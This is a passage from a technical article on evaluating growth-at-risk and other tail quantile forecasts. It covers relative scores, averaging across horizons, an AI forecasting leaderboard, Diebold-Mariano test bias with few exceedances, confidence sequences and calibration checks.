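| 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.74 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 2.14 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

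The ratio of the quantile-trend model's score to the random walk's falls from 0.83 one quarter ahead to 0.28 three years ahead because the random walk's score triples. The quantile-trend model's own score barely changes, from 0.58 to 0.60, so the lower ratio does not mean that the model forecasts better at long horizons than at short ones.

This is because a random walk adds up the shocks of every quarter until the target date. With constant volatility, the standard deviation of its forecast is about 3.5 times as large twelve quarters ahead as one quarter ahead. Actual inflation moved much less than that. At the median, where spread doesn't matter, the quantile-trend model's ratio three years ahead is 0.94, so the random walk's central forecast was only slightly worse. Almost all of the 72 percent gain at the 5% level therefore comes from the benchmark's tails being much too wide.

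The last column of the table re-bases the scores from the random walk to the unobserved-component model. Dividing two ratios with the same denominator gives the ratio of their numerators, so three years ahead the quantile-trend model's score relative to the unobserved-component model's is 0.28 / 0.30 = 0.93. The quantile-trend model therefore improves on the random walk by 72 percent, but on the unobserved-component model, a serious competitor, by only about 7 percent. Re-basing is exact as long as both ratios cover the same outcomes and use the same version of the score, but it magnifies rounding error, and the published figures are consistent with any value from 0.90 to 0.97.

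Changing the benchmark from the random walk to the unobserved-component model affects other entries differently. For the 95% quantile of US inflation three years ahead, the quantile-trend model's score is about half the random walk's but 37 percent worse than the unobserved-component model's (ratios of 0.52 and 0.38). For the 5% quantile in the euro area, it is 36 percent better (0.38 against 0.59), though only about three of the roughly 60 outcomes should fall below a 5% quantile. The asterisks for statistical significance in Pfarrhofer's table do not apply to these comparisons, because they come from tests against the random walk. Pfarrhofer also scored a predictive quantile for the unobserved-component model but a median estimate of the quantile for the quantile-trend model.

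Pfarrhofer also plotted the percentage difference between each model's recursive mean (another name for the cumulative mean) and the random walk's over time. The US plots show consistent relative improvements in the quantile-trend model after 1980 at all horizons. Under the update rule, an improving curve means that the years after 1980 were better than the model's earlier average, which included volatile periods in which it did badly. The curve can improve without the model beating the random walk. For the whole distribution one quarter ahead, the final ratio is 1.13, so the model's cumulative score was still 13% worse than the random walk's after forty years of improvement.

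In the euro area, the one-quarter-ahead curves show large early gains for all three of Pfarrhofer's candidates, then an abrupt reversal in the Great Recession, when they did substantially worse than the random walk. The recession came only about six years into the euro area holdout, when a few bad quarters could still change the average a lot. The margins are roughly constant afterwards, partly because each new quarter has less effect on a longer average. Even without this effect, a flat curve would mean that the models' performance relative to the benchmark stayed close to its past average, not that they performed as well as the benchmark.

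### Averaging over levels, horizons and series

Most studies produce many ratios, which researchers usually summarize as a single number in one of three ways. They add up the scores first and take a single ratio (the ratio of means), take the arithmetic mean of the ratios, or take their geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average log ratio. The four horizons in the table above show that the choice can matter.

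| Summary of the four horizons | Unobserved component | Quantile trend |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 0.416 | 0.405 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 0.478 | 0.480 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 0.449 | 0.439 |

The quantile-trend model scores better by two of the three methods and worse by the third, though by less than the rounding in the published ratios. For both models, the ratio of means is the lowest of the three because it gives the most weight to the twelve-quarter horizon, where the random walk's loss was largest.

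The ratio of means has the clearest interpretation, since it gives the proportional change in total loss. It also preserves the incentive to forecast honestly, for the same reason that a weighted average of quantile scores is proper. Pohle and colleagues compared two macroeconomic models, one with changing coefficients and one with fixed, by adding up the scores for growth, inflation and the federal funds rate over all horizons. The changing coefficients improved the density forecasts by 6.2 percent and the mean forecasts by 1.8 percent. The separate results varied strongly by horizon and variable, which is a reason to publish them beside the total.

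The disadvantage is that large scores outweigh small ones. In the total over 19 levels that Ortiz and Rodrigo used, for example, scores near the median are larger than scores in the tails. For a normal distribution, the expected score of the true quantile is proportional to the height of the bell curve at that quantile, so the median contributes almost four times as much as the 5% level, which makes up only 1.8 percent of the total. A model that halved the loss at the 5% level and changed nothing else would show an overall gain of 0.9 percent. The gain would be 2.6 percent with an arithmetic mean of the 19 ratios and 3.6 percent with a geometric mean. For growth-at-risk, it is better to report the 5% level separately than to look for an average that makes it visible.

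When the ratio of means combines different series, it depends on their units. The total for a set of countries depends mostly on the countries with the most volatile growth, and a total for growth in percent and employment in thousands would be meaningless. Taking ratios first removes the units. If every series has a ratio below 1, all three summaries must also be below 1, since each is some kind of average of the individual ratios. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) found this pattern when it compared a model that pools countries against separate quantile regressions for each country, over 95 quarters from 2000 to 2023. Every country's ratio of tail scores was below 1, and the average was 0.663, a reduction in loss of about 34 percent.

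When some ratios are above 1 and others are below it, the arithmetic mean can give contradictory results. If one model has half the other's loss on one series and twice its loss on a second, its ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25. Making the first model the benchmark also gives a mean of 1.25, so each model appears to be 25 percent worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 either way. More generally, changing the benchmark multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. Geometric means can therefore be converted to a new benchmark by dividing them by that benchmark's geometric mean.

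The drawback of the geometric mean is that it counts a given percentage change equally whatever the size of the loss, so halving a trivial loss offsets doubling a serious one. It is therefore suited to combining separate series whose losses can't be compared directly. Losses from different periods of one series are in the same units and should be added instead. In the eight-quarter example, the geometric mean of the single-quarter ratios is 0.85, even further from the correct 1.08 than the arithmetic mean.

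### A leaderboard for AI forecasting models

Developers of pretrained AI forecasting models use the same measure to compare models across many unrelated data sets. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, retail, health and economics. Its reference model, Seasonal Naive, repeats the last observed value from the same point in the season. For example, it uses last December's sales as the forecast for this December.

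For each series, the benchmark computes quantile scores (multiplied by 2) at nine levels from 10% to 90%, and divides them by the series' average absolute change from one season to the next to put series of different sizes on a common scale. It then averages the scaled scores within each task, over up to 20 forecast origins, and divides each model's average by Seasonal Naive's. It limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that no single task can dominate, takes the geometric mean over the 100 tasks, and subtracts that mean from 1 to give a skill score. The leaderboard also gives each model's win rate, which is the share of its comparisons with other models across all tasks in which it has the lower error.

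| Model | Type | Win rate | Skill score | Implied ratio to Seasonal Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 91.4% | 47.3% | 0.527 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 83.3% | 42.6% | 0.574 |
| CatBoost | Decision trees fitted to each task | 34.4% | 23.0% | 0.770 |
| Statistical ensemble | Average of classical methods | 45.5% | 20.7% | 0.793 |
| Seasonal Naive | Reference | 19.6% | 0% | 1 |

Re-basing shows the gap between the leading models more clearly. Chronos-2's ratio relative to TiRex is 0.527 / 0.574 = 0.92, so its loss is about 8 percent lower. The two middle rows show the same pattern as the eight quarters. The statistical ensemble wins more often than CatBoost, but CatBoost has the higher skill score because that score also depends on the size of the gains and losses.

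Papers on newer systems report higher skill scores. *TimeRSI* (2026), which uses AI agents to deploy pretrained forecasting models, ranked first among the systems it compared on all four of the benchmark's metrics, with a skill score of 55.8% on one of them, weighted quantile loss. This is not comparable with Chronos-2's 47.3%, because weighted quantile loss adds up errors before scaling and so gives more weight to series with large values. Skill scores from different benchmarks are even less comparable. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same geometric-mean formula, but its reference model repeats the last observed value regardless of season, which makes it much easier to beat on strongly seasonal data. None of fev-bench's nine quantile levels is below 10%, so a high rank on it is not evidence that a model can forecast a 5% quantile.

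## Testing a difference that rests on few tail outcomes

A relative quantile score of 0.9 may mean that the candidate forecasts better than the benchmark, or only that the holdout period happened to suit it. Economists usually try to distinguish the two with the Diebold-Mariano test (1995), which works well when many periods contribute to the difference between the models. When 5% quantiles are compared, most of the evidence comes from a few bad quarters, and the test then tends to favour the less cautious model.

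### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test uses the score differences, d_t = a_t − b_t, instead of the ratio. Its null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero, in which case the ratio of the two expected scores is 1. The statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V / n),

where d̄ is the mean over n periods and V is the long-run variance of the differences. In large samples DM is approximately standard normal if the null hypothesis is true, so a researcher testing at the 5 percent level rejects equal accuracy when DM is below −1.96 or above 1.96. (Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, prints the formula without the square root, which would make the result depend on the units of the outcome.)

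If the score differences are independent, V is their ordinary variance. Otherwise

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. With overlapping four-quarter outcomes, V can be about four times the ordinary variance, so a researcher who ignored the covariances would get a standard error half the correct size.

Most researchers estimate V with the Newey–West method, which gives less weight to covariances at longer lags so that the estimate cannot be negative. These weights also bias the estimate. With 70 quarters and a four-quarter horizon, a common rule uses three covariances with weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the true correlations are also 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the estimate is 2.75 times the ordinary variance instead of 4 times, so the standard error is about 17 percent too small. Including covariances at longer lags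 reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier.

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a small-sample correction in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and takes the critical values from a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 70 quarters and a horizon of four, the factor is 0.95. Jedrzejewska (2026), in *Reality Check and Predictive Ability Tests for Forecast Evaluation*, the manual for a software package, writes that the correction inflates the statistic at horizons above one. It does the opposite, since the factor is below 1, and so makes rejection harder.

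### Comparing methods or comparing models

A central bank choosing between two forecasting systems wants to know which will score better, given the estimation error in its coefficients. An economist may instead want to know whether financial conditions are related to the lower tail of growth at all, even if a short sample measures the relationship badly. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, divide the testing literature by these two questions.

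Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White developed the leading approach for comparing methods in 2006. Zhu and Timmermann (2020) explain in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that the approach assumes a rolling estimation window of fixed width and that its null hypothesis includes the effect of estimating the parameters. The fixed width keeps the estimation noise constant however long the holdout becomes. Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test of whether anything known at the forecast origin, such as financial conditions, predicts the score difference.

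Kenneth West's 1996 approach compares the underlying models. It tests whether the two expected scores would be equal at the true coefficients, and adjusts the standard error because the coefficients are estimated.

One of the two null hypotheses can be true and the other false for the same predictor. Adding a predictor whose true coefficient is zero to a 5% quantile regression with 100 observations raises the expected score by about 2.2 percent. The underlying models are equally good, but the smaller method is better because it does not have to estimate that coefficient. The larger method has the lower expected score only if the predictor's true effect lowers the score by more than the noise in estimating its coefficient raises it.

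Expanding windows complicate both comparisons. Estimation noise declines as data accumulate, so the expected difference between two methods changes every quarter and no single hypothesis describes it in all quarters. The problem is worse for nested models, such as those in the standard growth-at-risk comparison, where a regression on current growth is a special case of a regression on current growth and the NFCI. If the NFCI adds no predictive information, the two forecasts converge as the estimation window expands. The score differences and their variance then shrink towards zero, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic need not be normally distributed.

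A useless predictor's estimation error has only a small effect on the expected score, because the derivative of that score, F(q) − τ, is zero at the true quantile. Amburgey and McCracken showed that data revisions can change this. If researchers estimate the models on revised growth but score them against the first release, the quantile they estimate is no longer the best forecast of that release. The derivative is then nonzero, so small coefficient errors raise or lower the expected score in direct proportion, and the mean difference becomes approximately normal again. They derived a standard error for this case, but it requires partly predictable revisions, and in their simplest example it fails if the NFCI is uncorrelated with growth.

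Estimating both models once and never updating them can also invalidate the test. By chance, one model will get better coefficients and keep that advantage for the whole holdout. Even if the two methods are equally good on average over all possible estimation samples, the evidence for one of them with the actual sample will grow stronger as the holdout lengthens. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gave an example in which the test statistic grows without limit although the null hypothesis is true.

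Many researchers apply the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test to nested models with expanding windows. Kunst (2018) found that adding such tests to a forecast comparison tends to increase support for the simpler model. A significant gain from adding a predictor is therefore more convincing than the failure to find one. A researcher who wants the Giacomini–White interpretation can use a rolling window, but each estimate will then use fewer tail observations.

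### Where a tail score difference comes from

All these tests rely on an average over many periods settling down to something close to a normal distribution. For low quantiles this takes a long time, and the reason lies in the form of the score difference. We can write the quantile score as

QS = τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0).

Subtracting the score of forecast B from that of forecast A, the outcome cancels from the first term:

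d = τ(q_B − q_A) + [max(q_A − y, 0) − max(q_B − y, 0)].

The term τ(q_B − q_A) depends only on the forecasts, so it is known before the outcome. The term in brackets is zero unless the outcome falls below the higher of the two forecasts.

Suppose A is the higher, less cautious forecast, and let g = q_A − q_B be the gap between them. If the outcome is at or above q_A, the difference is −τg, and A scores better. If the outcome is below both forecasts, the difference is (1 − τ)g, and B scores better. As the outcome falls from q_A to q_B, the difference rises from −τg to (1 − τ)g. The table shows this for 5% forecasts of −1 and −3.

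| Outcome | Score of A (forecast −1) | Score of B (forecast −3) | Difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| −4 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| −30 | 27.55 | 25.65 | 1.90 |

In the lower tail, the higher, less cautious forecast scores better in every quarter without an exceedance, even if it is much too high. At the 5% level, one outcome below both forecasts cancels the advantage that forecast gained in 19 quarters without an exceedance, if the gap between the forecasts is the same. Once growth is below both forecasts, a deeper slump does not change the difference between their scores. A quarter like the second of 2020 therefore adds a great deal to both models' scores, but it adds to the difference only in proportion to the gap. In the upper tail, the lower forecast scores better in every quarter without an exceedance.

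A correct 5% quantile forecast produces two exceedances on average in 40 quarters. If exceedances are independent, the chance of having none is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 percent. If there are none, a ten-year comparison contains no evidence against the less cautious model, even if that model is flawed. Overlapping outcomes make a sample without exceedances more likely, because exceedances then tend to cluster.

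### Exceedances as the sample size

The score difference contains no news in a period without an exceedance. In Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, this observation becomes a theorem about how much data a comparison needs. The proof constructs two possible worlds for a fixed pair of forecasts. In one they are equally good, and in the other one of them is better by an average of Δ. The worlds differ only in how often exceedances occur. Any test that has at most a probability δ of choosing the wrong world needs at least

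τ(1 − τ) × (g² / Δ²) × ln(1 / 4δ)

periods. The table applies this bound with an error probability of 5 percent.

| Average difference Δ | Quantile level | Minimum number of periods | Exceedances expected from a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of τg | 5% | 122 | 6 |
| Half of τg | 1% | 637 | 6 |
| A quarter of τg | 5% | 489 | 24 |
| A quarter of τg | 1% | 2,549 | 25 |

Moving from the 5% level to the 1% level multiplies the required number of periods by about five but hardly changes the required number of exceedances. In this sense, the number of exceedances is the sample size. The bound applies to a deliberately difficult case, and other comparisons may be easier, but no refinement of the test can remove it. The result does not depend on heavy tails, because the outcomes in the proof take only two values.

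### Why the usual test favours the less cautious forecast

If a holdout contains no exceedances, the less cautious forecast scores better in every period. If the gap between the two forecasts is also constant, so is the score difference, which makes its estimated variance zero and the test statistic infinite. In the eight-quarter example of the cumulative ratio, a test after four quarters would have given this result in favour of the candidate, which was behind a quarter later. When the gap varies or there are one or two exceedances, the estimated variance is positive but often much too small.

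Coelho measured the resulting bias in simulations of two prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The score for an interval is, up to a constant, the sum of the quantile scores of its two ends. One interval was too narrow and the other too wide, by amounts that made their expected scores equal. A 5 percent test should therefore have found each interval significantly better 2.5 percent of the time. The table gives the results for 250 periods, with misses (outcomes outside the narrow interval) instead of exceedances.

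| Interval | Forecast errors | Expected misses | Narrow interval significantly better | Wide interval significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal | 69 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 95% | Normal | 24 | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | Normal | 7 | 12.0% | 0.3% |
| 80% | Heavy-tailed | 64 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 95% | Heavy-tailed | 18 | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| 99% | Heavy-tailed | 4 | 18.6% | 0.0% |

The error rate in favour of the narrow interval was more than twice its nominal level in every simulation with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some heavy-tailed simulations with as many as 63. A correct 5% forecast of quarterly growth takes 125 years on average to produce 25 misses. Normal critical values are therefore unreliable for almost every published test of growth-at-risk forecasts at the 5% level.

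Bauer had found the same bias in a simulation of daily financial returns with heavy tails. One forecaster used the correct distribution, and the other assumed a normal distribution with the same variance. The next table separates the significant results that favored the better forecaster from those that favored the worse one.

| Quantile level | Correct result, 251 days | Wrong result, 251 days | Correct result, 2,500 days | Wrong result, 2,500 days |
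|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 11.3% | 0.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 0.0% |

At the 1% level, a significant difference found in a year of data would usually favor the wrong model. When Bauer let volatility change over time, as it does in real markets, wrong results rose to 10.1 percent and correct ones fell to 0.5 percent.

The test appears to detect the error better at 5% and 10%, but part of this probably comes from its bias toward the less cautious forecaster. The 1% quantile of the heavy-tailed distribution is 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, against 2.33 for the normal, so at that level the bias helps the mistaken forecaster. At the 5% level the order is reversed, with 1.51 for the correct forecast and 1.64 for the normal one, so the bias helps the correct forecaster.

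Bauer also simulated a bank that understates its risk by reporting its 1.5% quantile as its 1% quantile. With 251 days of data, the test detected this error 1.0 percent of the time. When the bank instead overstated its risk by reporting its 0.5% quantile, the test detected the error 14.4 percent of the time.

### Significant results for seven stock indices

To see whether the bias appears in actual data, Coelho compared six standard risk models on seven stock indices, including the S&P 500 and Brazil's Bovespa, using prices from 2000 to September 2026. Each model forecast the next day's 2.5% quantile and expected shortfall, the average return beyond that quantile. Coelho scored the two forecasts jointly with a different loss function from the quantile score. As with the quantile score, the difference in loss between two models equals a value known in advance except on days with an exceedance.

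Coelho divided the data into windows of 250 days, the length banking regulators use, and ran the Diebold–Mariano test on every pair of models in every window. The typical window had nine days on which the return fell below at least one of the two quantile forecasts. Of 2,130 tests, 18 percent were significant, and 73 percent of those favoured the less cautious model. The average difference on all the remaining days contradicted 18.4 percent of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model and 6.9 percent of those that favoured the more cautious one.

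The evidence for this asymmetry is moderate. All the pairs for an index share the same returns, and crises hit several indices at once, so Coelho resampled whole calendar years to get a 95 percent interval for the difference between the two rates. It runs from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. Over the full period, 67 percent of results also favoured the less cautious model, so that model was often the better one. The bias is clearer at the 1 percent level, where the typical window had only four exceedances. At that level, the share favouring the less cautious model was 80 percent in the windows and 51 percent over the full period.

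### Which remedies work

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's small-sample correction barely helps, because it adjusts for noise in the variance estimate and the main problem is skewness in the score differences. The less cautious forecast scores slightly better in most periods and much worse in a few. For the 99% intervals with normal errors, the correction lowered the error rate only from 12.0 to 11.9 percent. A newer method, which estimates the long-run variance differently and widens the critical values to match, lowered it to 10.8 percent.

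A bootstrap-t test did much better. It shifts the observed score differences to have a mean of zero, draws new samples from them with replacement, and calculates the DM statistic in each sample. The critical values come from the distribution of these statistics instead of the normal distribution, so they can reflect the skewness. In Coelho's simulations, the error rate in favour of the narrow interval was at most 3.6 percent in every case except the 99% interval with heavy tails and four expected misses, where it was 6.4 percent. If the differences are correlated over time, researchers should draw blocks of consecutive periods instead of single periods.

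On the stock indices, the bootstrap-t test reduced the share of significant results that favoured the less cautious model from 73 to 51 percent. The remaining days contradicted 12.9 percent of the results favouring that model and 9.5 percent of the others, a much smaller gap than before. The details of the bootstrap matter, however, because the wrong-sign results remained when Bauer used one only to estimate the variance. A bootstrap also cannot make up for missing tail outcomes, because if the holdout contains no exceedance, no sample drawn from it will contain one.

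Very heavy tails can make the Diebold–Mariano test fail in a different way, because the test assumes that the score differences have a finite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) show in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* that when the variance is infinite, a 5 percent test can reject a true null hypothesis as often as 70 percent of the time, and a longer sample does not help. With the quantile score, this can happen only if the forecasts are sometimes extremely far apart, because the score difference can never exceed the gap between them, however extreme the outcome. Such gaps can arise when a volatility model reacts to market turmoil and its competitor does not.

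One remedy is subsampling, which takes the test's critical values from the same statistic calculated on many short stretches of the data. In a comparison of risk forecasts for emerging-market currencies, one volatility model was significantly better than each of nine competitors by the standard test. With subsampling, the test could no longer reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past returns were as good as the sophisticated ones. Quarterly growth forecasts are less likely to have this problem, and most holdout samples are too short to divide into useful stretches.

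Whatever test they choose, researchers should follow Coelho's recommendation to report how many periods had an exceedance of the higher forecast. This count takes one line of code to compute and is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the length of the holdout.

### Testing a curve after looking at it

The usual critical values assume that the researcher chose the test's end date without seeing the scores. A researcher violates this assumption by looking at a plot of the cumulative score, seeing that the candidate's lead over the benchmark is largest in 2012, and testing the difference up to that year. Even if the two models are equally good, the cumulative difference moves up and down by chance, so the candidate will look best at some date. Testing up to that date selects the most favourable of many possible results.

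If the score differences are independent and normally distributed, a researcher who tests at the 5 percent level on 20 equally spaced dates and reports any significant result has about a 25 percent chance of a false finding. With 100 dates the chance is about 37 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of dates grows. An ordinary test is valid only if the researcher fixes the end date in advance, typically at the end of the holdout.

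Giacomini and Barbara Rossi designed the fluctuation test (2010) for researchers who want to know whether relative performance changed. It moves a window of w periods through the holdout, calculates the mean score difference m in each position, and takes the largest value of

√w × |m| / √V,

where V comes from the whole holdout. The critical value allows for the search over positions. If the window covers 30 percent of the holdout, it is about 3 instead of 1.96.

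The higher threshold makes differences harder to detect when exceedances are scarce. In one example, the holdout has 100 quarters, the window has 30, the two 5% forecasts differ by a constant, and independent outcomes fall either below both forecasts (an exceedance) or above both. Because V is estimated from the whole holdout, a window without an exceedance gives a statistic of only about 1.3, which does not produce a false finding. But the statistic passes 3 only if the window contains at least six exceedances, when a correct forecast would produce one or two. For a single quantile of quarterly growth, the test will rarely detect anything less than a severe failure.

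Demetrescu and colleagues also point out that the fluctuation test's critical values are generally wrong when estimation noise matters or volatility changes over time, and that its long windows can average away short episodes. They propose much shorter windows relative to the holdout, with critical values from extreme value theory. Estimation noise then becomes negligible in large samples, so researchers can compare the underlying models even when forecasters do not disclose their methods. On US survey forecasts of growth, inflation, unemployment and housing starts, the test showed that professional forecasters typically beat simple statistical models mainly in recessions, which are short, and did about as well as the models in calmer times.

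That result matters for reading a cumulative plot, but the test is hard to use for a 5% quantile because shorter windows contain even fewer exceedances. Its null hypothesis is also stricter than the Diebold–Mariano test's, because it requires the expected difference to be zero in every period. A rejection therefore does not establish that either model was better overall, since each may have been better at a different time.

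### Confidence sequences

After each period, a confidence sequence gives an interval for the average expected score difference so far, with at least a 95 percent chance that all the intervals contain the true values. A researcher can therefore look at the plot every quarter, stop at any time, or pick the most striking date afterwards without losing this guarantee.

Coelho's version for tail forecasts works like a series of bets. For each possible value m of the average difference, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the actual differences will be larger than m. If m is the true average, the bets are no better than fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 dollars. The lower end of the interval is the largest m for which the gambler has reached 40 dollars by now. A second gambler, betting in the opposite direction, determines the upper end.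 When the interval no longer includes zero, the researcher can declare one of the forecasts better.

To set fair bets, the gambler must know the range of possible score differences before each outcome. With quantile forecasts, the gambler always knows this range, because the difference must lie between −τg and (1 − τ)g. The method therefore requires only that the forecasts be made before the outcome. It doesn't assume that outcomes follow a particular distribution, that volatility is constant or that either model is accurate.

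A confidence sequence's guarantee applies to the average score difference expected just before each outcome becomes known. For growth over four quarters, three are already known by then. The interval is still valid, but it does not describe expected accuracy when the forecast is made, which is what most users of a year-ahead forecast care about. Confidence sequences are therefore easier to interpret for one-step-ahead forecasts.

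They also need more data. In Coelho's simulations, the sequence needed two to three times as many periods as the Diebold–Mariano test to detect a real difference equally often. At every interval level from 80% to 99.5%, it took a median of between 126 and 237 misses to separate a correct interval from a wrong one. At one miss every 20 quarters, 126 misses would take 630 years. In the 250-day windows of stock returns, the sequence never established that either model was worse.

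The confidence sequence was more cautious, and its results were more reliable, in a test on seven public data sets, including electricity prices and road traffic, with six methods for producing 99% intervals. Coelho applied both procedures to the first half of each data set and checked the results against the second half. The Diebold–Mariano test gave 49 significant results, of which 90 percent had the same sign in the second half. The confidence sequence gave only 15, but all of them had the same sign in the second half.

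An asymptotic confidence sequence, which is valid only in large samples, gives less protection. Coelho also tried one with 99% intervals on two equally good forecasters, and it wrongly excluded zero at some point in about 60 percent of simulations with normal errors and about 75 percent with heavy-tailed errors. Most of these failures came before many misses had occurred.

A confidence sequence will therefore usually be inconclusive for growth-at-risk forecasts. It is more useful for risk models with thousands of daily forecasts, particularly when a bank or regulator monitors them continuously.

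### Many candidates against one benchmark

Published tables often compare a benchmark with many candidates at several quantile levels and horizons. A table with six candidates, five levels and four horizons contains 120 tests. If no candidate differed from the benchmark, about six of those tests would still be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 64 percent. Forecasts from similar models are correlated, which lowers that figure but makes false findings appear in groups, so several neighbouring significant results are weaker evidence than they seem.

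According to Jedrzejewska's manual, testing each candidate separately does not control this error. White's Reality Check (2000) tests whether the best candidate's gain over the benchmark is larger than luck could explain. It bootstraps the score differences of all candidates together, assuming that none beats the benchmark, and records the largest average gain in each sample. The actual best gain must exceed nearly all of these for the test to reject that assumption. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) divides each gain by its standard error and reduces the influence of very poor candidates, which can otherwise hide a good one. A rejection in either test means only that at least one candidate beats the benchmark. To identify which ones do, researchers can use Romano and Wolf's stepwise version or divide the 5 percent error rate equally among the candidates.

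The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, does not need a benchmark. It tests whether all the models are equally accurate, removes the worst one if it rejects equality, and repeats this until it no longer rejects. The remaining models should include the best one with a chosen level of confidence.

These procedures correct for the number of comparisons but not for the shortage of exceedances. Bauer applied the model confidence set to five models of simulated returns, one of which was the true model. For 1% quantiles with 251 days of data and the heaviest tails, the procedure eliminated the true model in 22% of simulations, but eliminated a version with normal tails, which underestimated the risk, in only 2%. At the 5% and 10% levels, it eliminated the worse models more often than the better ones.

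The count of candidates should include every version the researcher tried, not only those in the published table. It is better to choose one quantile level and one horizon for the main test in advance and present the others as supporting evidence. Otherwise, the correction for 120 tests will make any real gain at the 5% level almost impossible to detect.

### Leaving out one episode

Researchers can check a growth-at-risk comparison by recalculating the relative score several times, leaving out a different recession or crisis each time. If the result holds every time, it does not depend on a single event. This simple check is often more informative than a p-value.

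Many results will not survive leaving out one recession, because the score difference gives much more weight to quarters when growth is below both forecasts than to quarters when it is above both. Suppose two 5% forecasts are always one point apart, and a holdout of 100 quarters includes two recessions, each with three quarters of growth below both forecasts. Relative to the more cautious model, the less cautious one loses 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 in those six quarters and gains 94 × 0.05 = 4.7 in the others, so the more cautious model is ahead by 1.0. If one recession is left out, and it lasted four quarters including the three below both forecasts, the more cautious model is behind by 1.8.

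Removing a recession favours the less cautious model, because it removes the quarters a cautious forecast is meant for. The change of sign therefore does not prove that the more cautious model is worse. Like an average over recessions alone, this check selects periods by their outcomes, so it cannot rank the forecasts. It does show how many separate events support the conclusion, which is two in this example. A fairer version also repeats the calculation without calm periods of the same length, to show how much the ratio changes when the recessions are kept.

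The check can also show what kind of advantage a model has. In *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function*, Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of their method for combining forecasts to volatile periods, which were the financial crisis for euro-area growth and the post-pandemic surge for US inflation. A central bank may want exactly this kind of advantage, but each of these periods is a single event, however many quarters it lasted.

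When outcomes overlap, the researcher should leave out every outcome that includes any quarter of the episode. The researcher should also keep the models' original coefficients, because re-estimating them without the crisis would change the forecasts as well as the sample of scores.

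## Checking calibration and other things a relative score hides

A model can beat its benchmark by a wide and statistically significant margin and still state unreliable probabilities. Suppose the outcome is standard normal, so the true 5% quantile is −1.645. If a forecaster quotes −1.20 instead, outcomes fall below the forecast 11.5 percent of the time, more than twice as often as they should, but the expected quantile score rises only from 0.103 to 0.116. Against a benchmark that always quotes −1.00, which has an expected score of 0.133, this forecaster would have a relative score of 0.87. That score shows a 13 percent improvement over the benchmark but doesn't show how often outcomes fall below the forecast.

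The score does not show the direction of the error either. A forecast of −2.23 also has an expected score of 0.116, but outcomes fall below it only 1.3 percent of the time. A bank that held enough capital to cover the first forecast would run short in about one period in nine, while a bank that covered the second would be holding capital against a shock that comes about once in 78 periods. The factor model in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) forecasts the tails of 116 variables about as accurately overall as quantile regressions do, but a separate check of how often outcomes fell in the tails showed that it overstates risk.

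Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, given what was known when the forecasts were made. Forecasts that are right on average can still fail this condition, for example by being too low in calm years and too high before recessions.

### Splitting the score into three parts

A mean quantile score can be written as

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

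Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, the sample quantile of the holdout outcomes, and is the same for every model. To find the other two parts, the researcher runs a quantile regression of the outcomes on the forecasts at level τ and treats the fitted values as recalibrated forecasts. Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration improves the score. Discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant forecast, so it measures how well the original forecasts separated risky periods from safe ones.

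Two forecasts with the same mean score can have very different parts:

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean score | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

A and B have the same relative score against any benchmark. A is better for someone who has to use the forecasts as they stand, because its stated probabilities are closer to the truth. B contains more information about when risk is high, so it is better for someone who can correct the forecasts first.

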